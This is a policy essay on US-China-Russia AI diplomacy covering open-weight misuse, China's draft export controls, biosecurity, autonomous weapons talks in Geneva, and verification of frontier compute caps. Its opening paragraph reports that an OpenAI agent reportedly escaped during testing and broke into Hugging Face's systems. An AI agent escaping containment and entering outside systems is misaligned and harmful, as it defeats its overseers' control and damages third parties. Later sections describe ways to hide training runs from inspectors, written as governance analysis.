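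Open models also help defenders. Xiao recounts that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an open model from Zhipu helped contain it.

Experts disagree about whether diplomats should discuss open-weight models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) calls open-weight governance unusually promising, provided both sides negotiate in good faith. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would discuss weapons-related misuse and hacking but exclude open-source policy. They are right that a dispute over open models in general could derail the talks. But talks on misuse that excluded downloadable models would fail to address the easiest way around every other restriction.

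### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict technology for finding security flaws. A commerce ministry spokesman told Xinhua that such tools could threaten China's security and everyone else's if non-state actors got hold of them, which is close to what Bessent said in May. The ministry added that the controls were not aimed at any country.

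The draft also restricts the core technology of large models. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10^26 calculations, or floating-point operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

These thresholds would cover the strongest Chinese models, but most of them would qualify for exceptions. The announcement by China's commerce ministry (2026) exempts technology that is already public. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would all be exempt. New open-source releases would get licences almost automatically, and the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model online. A company could therefore publish a general model that writes malware, even though it could not sell a malware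 generator abroad.

Rong interprets the draft mainly as a defence of Chinese "technological sovereignty" after Meta tried to buy the AI agent company Manus. That motive explains the exceptions better than fear of terrorists does. Still, the draft gives Chinese officials a way to learn about releases in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies already have to register, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process for open release within a week. Officials could add a safety test at that point.

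*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot has already removed hacking-related data from the training of one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping its general coding skills. This limit should last longer than one created by training the model to refuse, because the model has less hacking knowledge for a user to unlock. But someone could presumably teach a model that programs well to break into computers, just as a skilled programmer can learn to.

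Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead, AsiaOne reported. A lead helps companies that can afford the best defensive tools, but a small hospital with old software will remain vulnerable to attackers using last year's free model.

### Russia's useful criminals

Before he met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" But prosecution requires an arrest, and many ransomware gangs operate from Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Some gangs program their software to skip computers with Russian-language settings, because Russian police rarely pursue hackers who attack only foreigners.

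Some of these hackers also work for the state. In 2019 the US Treasury said that the leader of one gang, Evil Corp, had worked for Russia's security service. But Russia can act against such gangs when it chooses. In January 2022, after American requests, the service detained 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and cooperation largely stopped.

This undermines the logic of the nuclear precedent. Terrorists with a nuclear weapon would threaten every government, whereas a gang that robs American hospitals brings money into Russia and may help its intelligence services. Better AI makes such a gang more useful to Russia, and the gang can download models from China or elsewhere. Russia would lose these benefits by stopping the gang, so it would want something in return.

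China has more in common with the United States on fraud, because criminal compounds in South-East Asia defraud people in both countries. Xiao lists AI-enabled fraud as a possible topic. Police in the two countries could exchange the phone numbers and bank accounts the gangs use without an agreement on open models.

### Starting with biology

Biological weapons are a better subject for a first agreement than hacking, despite the quarrel over COVID-19. An epidemic started by terrorists could reach all three countries, so no government could safely use them against its rivals. Hacking would also be harder to restrict, because intelligence agencies want models that can hack and ordinary programmers need models with many of the same skills, while far fewer customers need help growing a dangerous pathogen.

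Developers may also be able to remove this knowledge more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models without text on biological threats. The models resisted long attempts to retrain them on such text, although they could still use the information if a user supplied it. The experiment does not prove that the method would work on the largest models, which can infer more on their own.

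The United States and China could each require developers to filter out this material and test for what remains before publishing a model's weights. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because each country's testers can download the other's open models and question them. Testers would find a violation only after release, when it was too late to recall the model, but the company would have to expect to be caught, unlike the people running a secret biological laboratory.

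Russia has little to contribute on AI models, but it has laboratories and DNA suppliers. The committee for resolution 1540 is an obvious place to include Russia, since all three countries are members and the committee's mandate runs until November 2032. The resolution already obliges states to control materials and technology that could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee could recommend screening DNA orders as one way to meet that obligation, without negotiating a new treaty or settling disputes over what any country's laboratories have done.

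## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations talks in Geneva

An agreement on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, would restrict the armed forces of the governments that signed it, whereas an agreement against bioterrorism would mostly restrict people outside those governments. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they failed to open negotiations on a treaty, mainly because Russia and the United States objected.

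### A forum where any member can refuse

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, now five, on subjects such as mines and incendiary weapons. The convention's 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia, decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

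The members have sometimes reached agreement by consensus. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them much, and the United States, China and Russia all later accepted the ban. Few commanders wanted such a weapon, and the protocol exempts rangefinders and other lasers that blind someone by accident. Since then the members have added only one protocol, in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

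In 2016 governments set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the group's name, most participants are diplomats and defence officials, and every member state may attend. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Governments could easily accept these principles because they mostly restated existing law and left open how much control a person must have.

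At the next review conference, in December 2021, the members could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States in particular. In 2023 the members gave the expert group three years to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats could therefore write possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

### What the experts argued about

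The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes growing support for rules in two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and limit how armed forces use the rest. States did not agree on which weapons belonged in which tier.

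Much of the argument was over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to remove it, because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon designed to injure people or destroy buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack a target. Others thought that "select" already included "identify", and that naming both would narrow the scope. Some of the caution arose because a loose definition might include weapons that armies have used for decades, such as guided missiles.

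The chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to settle how much control people must have over the weapons. Most states liked it, partly because the right amount of control depends on the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But participants disagreed about whether the law of war already requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that it does. The United States considered them useful guidance on how to obey the law, not a legal requirement in themselves.

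### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. Consensus shows only that no delegation objected. The figure in OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* is the convention's total membership, not a count of governments that expressly accepted the report.

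The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, also reports that Russia, the United States and some other states weakened provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer contains:

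- references to the design and development of weapons, which would have given engineers duties before a weapon reached the battlefield
- the reference to all of international law, which the drafters narrowed to the law of war, leaving out human rights law and therefore most police use
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

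The United States and Russia also had several provisions on human control over AI decisions removed, and the changes came too fast for small delegations to follow, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Lenta.ru. Some language on human control survived, but governments immediately qualified it. Türkiye, for example, stated for the record that the language created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

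Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended the cuts in comments to Lenta.ru, saying that the two countries had removed value judgements and brought the text into line with existing law. Everyone values human dignity, he said, but he questioned how it could be turned into treaty provisions. That is a reasonable question, but it does not explain why predictability and traceability were also cut. Armies already test weapons for predictability, meaning whether they behave as expected, and traceability means being able to work out afterwards why a weapon attacked a particular target. Removing these terms is consistent with Russia's June paper on military AI, which rejected reliability as a subject for international discussion.

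### How the November conference ended

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes his plan and reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October.

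Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the review conference, Monday 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The fullest account of the drafting is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is specific and agrees with other reports. A majority supported negotiating a protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening, the day of Trump and Xi's reported understanding in Shenzhen, delegates had put brackets around all the operative parts of the proposal to show that they were in dispute. Supporters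 then gave way step by step:

1. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood.
2. During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

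Russia reportedly refused to accept either the word "negotiate" or the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

The expert group now has until 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task does go slightly further than the previous one, which was to draft only elements of an instrument.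 But Russia or the United States can still veto the result in 2028, as either could in 2026.

China drew much less attention. When two EU diplomats told Politico which countries besides Russia had resisted binding rules, they named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, but not China. Because Russia and the United States objected openly, the Chinese delegation did not have to reveal what agreement it would have signed.

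### What the three governments want

The United States prefers existing law and voluntary principles. Since 2018 its diplomats in Geneva have also argued that more precise weapons can spare civilians, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. A 2012 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that does not require a person to approve each attack.

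The American position has hardened under Trump. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it promises to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The United States wants to build these weapons before its rivals do, not to keep every weapon under close human control.

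Russia considers the existing law of war sufficient and sees no need for new rules. According to Jurist, Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework.

The war in Ukraine explains much of Russia's reluctance. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides use AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Jamming is so common that pilots often lose the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. Software that recognises the target and steers the last few hundred metres can complete the attack without that link. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and choose targets by itself. Activists say armies have used drones that strike independently in a few cases, but such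 weapons are not yet in wide use, according to the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that hardly anyone would build one. Its paper for the expert group that year listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that can exceed what people expect. A drone that its operator can switch off would not meet this definition. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so such a ban would add very little.

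The difference between this definition and the usual one is large:

| Weapon | Does it select and attack targets without further human action? | Does it have all five Chinese features? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that continues towards a tank its pilot chose before losing the link | Arguably not, because a person chose the target | No |
| A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Yes | No, because the crew can switch it off |
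| Israel's Harpy drone, which circles an area and dives on any radar it detects | Yes | No, because it looks for one kind of target |
| A swarm that hunts people, changes its own methods and cannot be recalled | Yes | Probably |

China's definition of autonomous weapons lets its diplomats support a ban while American diplomats oppose it. The definition also has practical value for China's armed forces, because China bought Harpy drones in the 1990s. In December 2025 China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages, despite its public support for a binding instrument.

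### Efforts outside the convention

Other governments have looked for forums without the consensus rule, or for commitments mild enough that no state would block them. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. GCSP reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration.

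The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Russia's June paper attacked, took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Dutch government started them to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. It did not invite Russia, because of the invasion of Ukraine. The United States endorsed the statements from the first two summits, while China endorsed only the first. Neither country signed the 2026 statement, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government fears that its restraint would help a less careful enemy. Kenya plans to host a fourth summit in April 2027.

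A majority of the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution over any country's objection, but the resolution is not binding. The assembly adopted a resolution on military AI on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China voted for it. The resolution required little more than three days of informal discussion in Geneva. Klare reports that the American delegation nevertheless objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

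The United States stayed away from those discussions in June 2026. Russia attended and repeated its proposal to use the UN Disarmament Commission. GCSP calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, because American opposition to discussing emerging technologies had kept that commission from meeting formally this year. China attended, supported a new UN process, and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. None of these positions required the three countries to accept a limit on any weapon.

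### Why a nuclear promise was easier

In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and neither gave up anything he wanted. Autonomous weapons are different because a commander whose drones keep losing their radio links wants software that can finish the attack. Giving up that software would mean losing drones, and perhaps soldiers, every day of a war.

The nuclear promise also concerned a single decision that only a handful of people can make, whereas autonomy in conventional weapons comes in degrees. A pilot may choose one tank, any tank in a column, or any vehicle in a square kilometre over the next hour, with each option leaving more of the target selection to software. Engineers can therefore design a weapon that falls just below whatever limit on autonomy diplomats set.

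Neither promise is easy to verify, and a government could gain a good deal by breaking a promise on autonomous weapons. The same drone may fly under a pilot's control or choose its own targets, and an observer would see no difference. Investigators who recovered the wreck might find targeting software without learning whether anyone had switched it on. The attacker's own records would often be the only good evidence. When the drafters removed traceability from the September text, they dropped a requirement that might have preserved such records. Rules about how a drone behaves near ships avoid this problem because observers can check compliance by radar.

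The forum also explains some of the difference. In 2025, the United States and Russia both voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, so they resist broad multilateral texts even when they agree with much of the content. But talks among fewer countries would still face the obstacle that autonomous drones are useful in Ukraine.

### The landmine precedent

Campaigners reply that a treaty can change behaviour even if the major powers stay out. Fortune (2021) reported that some people already thought failure in Geneva might be the best opportunity in years, because it freed willing governments to act elsewhere. Their precedent is the ban on anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the members of the same convention agreed only to restrict these mines. Canada then invited the countries that wanted a ban to negotiate one themselves, and they finished it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined,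 but the United States, China and Russia did not.

The ban on anti-personnel mines had real effects at first. The legal trade in them nearly stopped, and members destroyed tens of millions of them. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States made almost no use of anti-personnel mines after 1991, and allies such as Norway and Italy had American stocks removed from their territory.

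Countries did not follow the norm against mines where a war made the weapons valuable. Russia has laid them across Ukraine, and in December 2025 it cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty. The United States, which had limited its own use of mines, approved sending them to Ukraine in November 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the treaty. Their governments judged it too dangerous to give up a weapon that their most likely enemy was using.

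The prospects for banning autonomous weapons look more like those for mines in 2025, when several European countries moved to leave the treaty banning them, than in 1997, when the treaty was signed. Autonomous weapons are already useful in the war in Ukraine, and both sides are improving them. They are also harder to stigmatise than mines. Anyone can recognise a mine and the injury it causes, whereas the victim of a drone cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

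A treaty among willing states could still define autonomous weapons, which the expert group never fully managed to do, and require members to keep records of how their weapons chose targets. It could also affect the United States through its allies, as the mine ban did, if members refused to host or help operate weapons the treaty forbade. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the EU diplomats said that the states resisting binding rules in November included Britain, Japan and South Korea, three of the allies whose refusal would matter most to American planners.

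## Limits on the most advanced AI and the computing power behind it

Some researchers and company leaders want the United States and China to cap, slow or pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This would go much further than a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would restrict one use of AI. The closest precedent for such limits is the pair of agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, which limited the weapons that mattered most to the United States and the Soviet Union.

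### What the 1972 agreements limited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, produced an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

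Both sides could check these limits from a distance. Soviet leaders had long refused on-site inspections, so the agreements relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence work, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A missile silo takes months to build and is hard to hide. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its own weapons from them.

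In 1967 Kosygin angrily rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. By 1972 racing had come to look futile, because each government accepted that the other could overwhelm any defence by building more missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that much of the American nuclear advantage disappeared from the early 1960s onwards. Each side's later attempts to get ahead made deterrence less stable, which led both to arms control.

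Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, and the interim agreement capped only launchers. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile and added thousands to their arsenals without breaking the limit.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Chips are fairly easy to count at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

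Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to run an old one for customers. Fujimoto and Benz draw a comparison with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked like it. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

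The American and Chinese leaders see a point in racing. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

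### A cap on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the most detailed proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and use "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, not as Trump's name for AI in general. Their plan has five parts:

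1. Governments would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
2. They would find existing chips and move any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.
3. They would track new chips from the factory.
4. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing.
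5. Governments would restrict research that makes AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.

A council led by the United States and China would oversee the agreement. People could keep using existing models, but new ones would face a severe cap. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the computing power the agreement would permit, and the threshold in China's draft export controls is a hundred times the proposed cap. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would cede the American lead, forgo useful technology and hurt financial markets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

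They set the limit low partly because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 in about four years. At the fastest rate, the same drop would take little more than a year. A cap on computing alone would therefore have the same weakness as the 1972 cap on launchers.

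This is why the plan also restricts research, which may be the hardest part to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of researchers who can advance frontier AI and interviewing them regularly. That would be much less effective once AI systems did the research themselves.

### What the checks would find

Small hidden data centres are the weakest point, because many could be large enough to break the agreement but too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about three days, while sixteen would need about five years.

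Only some frontier AI chips can be traced through public records. The research group Epoch AI located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

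Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on tracking chips instead of hunting for buildings. They describe several technical checks:

- **Location:** a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is.
- **Repeated work:** a data centre keeps a log of its computing jobs, and inspectors run a sample again on computers that both sides trust.
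- **Slow connections:** groups of perhaps 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. That is enough to send text to customers, but too little to train a large model across many groups.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Little that rivals cannot already see |
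| Tracking from the factory | New chips that disappear | Chips that smugglers moved earlier | Customers and military purchases |
| Location signals | Chips that someone has moved | Older chips, or one whose secret key someone has copied | The chip's general location |
| Repeated work | False logs | Work on undeclared chips | Code and data, if the shared computers leak |
| Slow connections | Large runs spread over many groups | Training methods that need little communication | Little about the work itself |
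| Inspectors in data centres | Extra chips and altered equipment | Secret sites | The building's layout and security |
| Inspectors in company offices | Banned research and training | Secret government projects | Research methods and plans |

Scher and Thiergart wrote that the great majority of these checks needed years of development, although physical access could often substitute for missing technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, three using chips or attached devices and three relying on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating might have to defeat several at once, but significant technical progress is still needed.

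Advances in training may also make the limits harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If such methods keep improving, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small job.

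All these checks work better before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so no government could prove it had deleted every copy.

### Inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need not wait for better technology to slow AI development. Under this proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read, but not change, their messages, code and records of chip use. They could check for banned research, starting with the jobs that used the most computing power. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work on their own.

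This would expose almost everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, through departing staff, bribery and hacking, and they point out that Americans and Russians once counted warheads at each other's bases. But inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how to build one, and reading an AI company's code would teach them a good deal about how to build its model. The United States would also give away more than it received while American companies lead.

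A narrower inspection would reveal less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitors. Companies could also practise inspections in their own countries. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Such access would not satisfy the Chinese government, but it would show how much an inspector needs to see.

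### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary pause. They expect governments to restrain one another by threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The term is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

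According to this argument, a country that pulls far ahead in AI endangers everyone if it loses control of its system, and may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and data centres are easy to attack. Spies could tamper with the training, hackers could shut down the cooling or the power, and as a last resort a government could fire missiles at the buildings. A country that expects such attacks has less reason to race.

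Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims and puts a probability on each:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

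Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that the theory works as described. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how many conditions must hold. Delaney also lists the main objections. Nuclear weapons might protect China even from a country with superintelligence. Chinese leaders might expect to catch up, perhaps by stealing the model. AI improves gradually, so there may be no clear moment to strike. An attack on American soil could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

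A threat of covert sabotage is believable, because uncertainty can also deter and a government could begin with a small cyberattack to show where its limit lies. A Chinese threat to launch missiles at an American data centre is much less believable, because China would be risking nuclear war over a danger that its leaders might not be sure existed.

The threat of sabotage could make a bargain more likely by creating an incentive for restraint that is now missing. If a large lead invited attack, countries would gain less from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat would give governments leverage to demand inspections, and that the owner of an ordinary data centre would want to prove it was harmless. Delaney thinks that a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI.

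But fear of sabotage also encourages governments to bury data centres or spread computing work across many sites, which would make chips harder to count. An inspector's list of locations would help a saboteur. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a company might blame a foreign government for its own mistake.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation. The US government would be hard to persuade, since it left the treaty in 2002 and Trump is planning a new missile shield.

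### Unequal computing power

Epoch counts 20.2 million chips and attributes 1.12 million of them, about 6 per cent, to China. China's true share may be higher, because some chips have no known owner and Chinese companies also rent computing abroad.

This gap affects what kind of limit each side would accept. A uniform cap on training would restrict American companies more, because they have more computing power. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American lead, and the Chinese government would probably reject it for the same reason it rejects nuclear limits. In 1972 the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it had more warheads and bombers. Congress still disliked the deal and asked for equal limits in future treaties. An AI agreement would need a similar trade between different advantages, but a lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in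 launchers or warheads.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The rule it issued just before the Shenzhen summit also requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those abroad. Easing these controls is the most obvious concession American negotiators could offer, but it would also help China catch up.

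US export controls on chips both help and hinder verification. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to tolerate smuggling, which leaves no formal records. China would have to declare chips that American law had forbidden it to buy before an accurate count could begin, so the United States would probably have to offer an amnesty.

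Russia need not join a first agreement, since its companies make none of the leading models and its officials hope to use Chinese chips, which China could subject to the same monitoring. Russia would need to join a lasting limit, however, because it could host hidden chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' projects, because it cannot compete by building its own.

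### The politics of autumn 2026

Pressure for a slowdown came first from the people building the technology. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Investors therefore have a strong reason to oppose a pause.

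In September Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called for slower AI progress but not a halt. He proposed that companies in democracies coordinate, and that their governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by December he backed a pause only if it was verifiable and included China. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise concludes that a conditional pause would need both the United States and China, though it treats Anthropic's warnings partly as long-term positioning.

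Xi said at the White House on 24 September that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that this was the first time he and Trump had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But Xi did not propose a cap, and a leader whose companies are behind gives up little by urging general caution. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation.

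On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A UN framework would suit Xi's government better than it would suit Trump's. A year might be enough to agree on a statement of principles, but it is very little time to negotiate inspections.

The United States could also start by limiting its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The United States wouldn't need Xi's consent, but Trump would still have to abandon his objection to regulation.

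### Whether rapid progress helps

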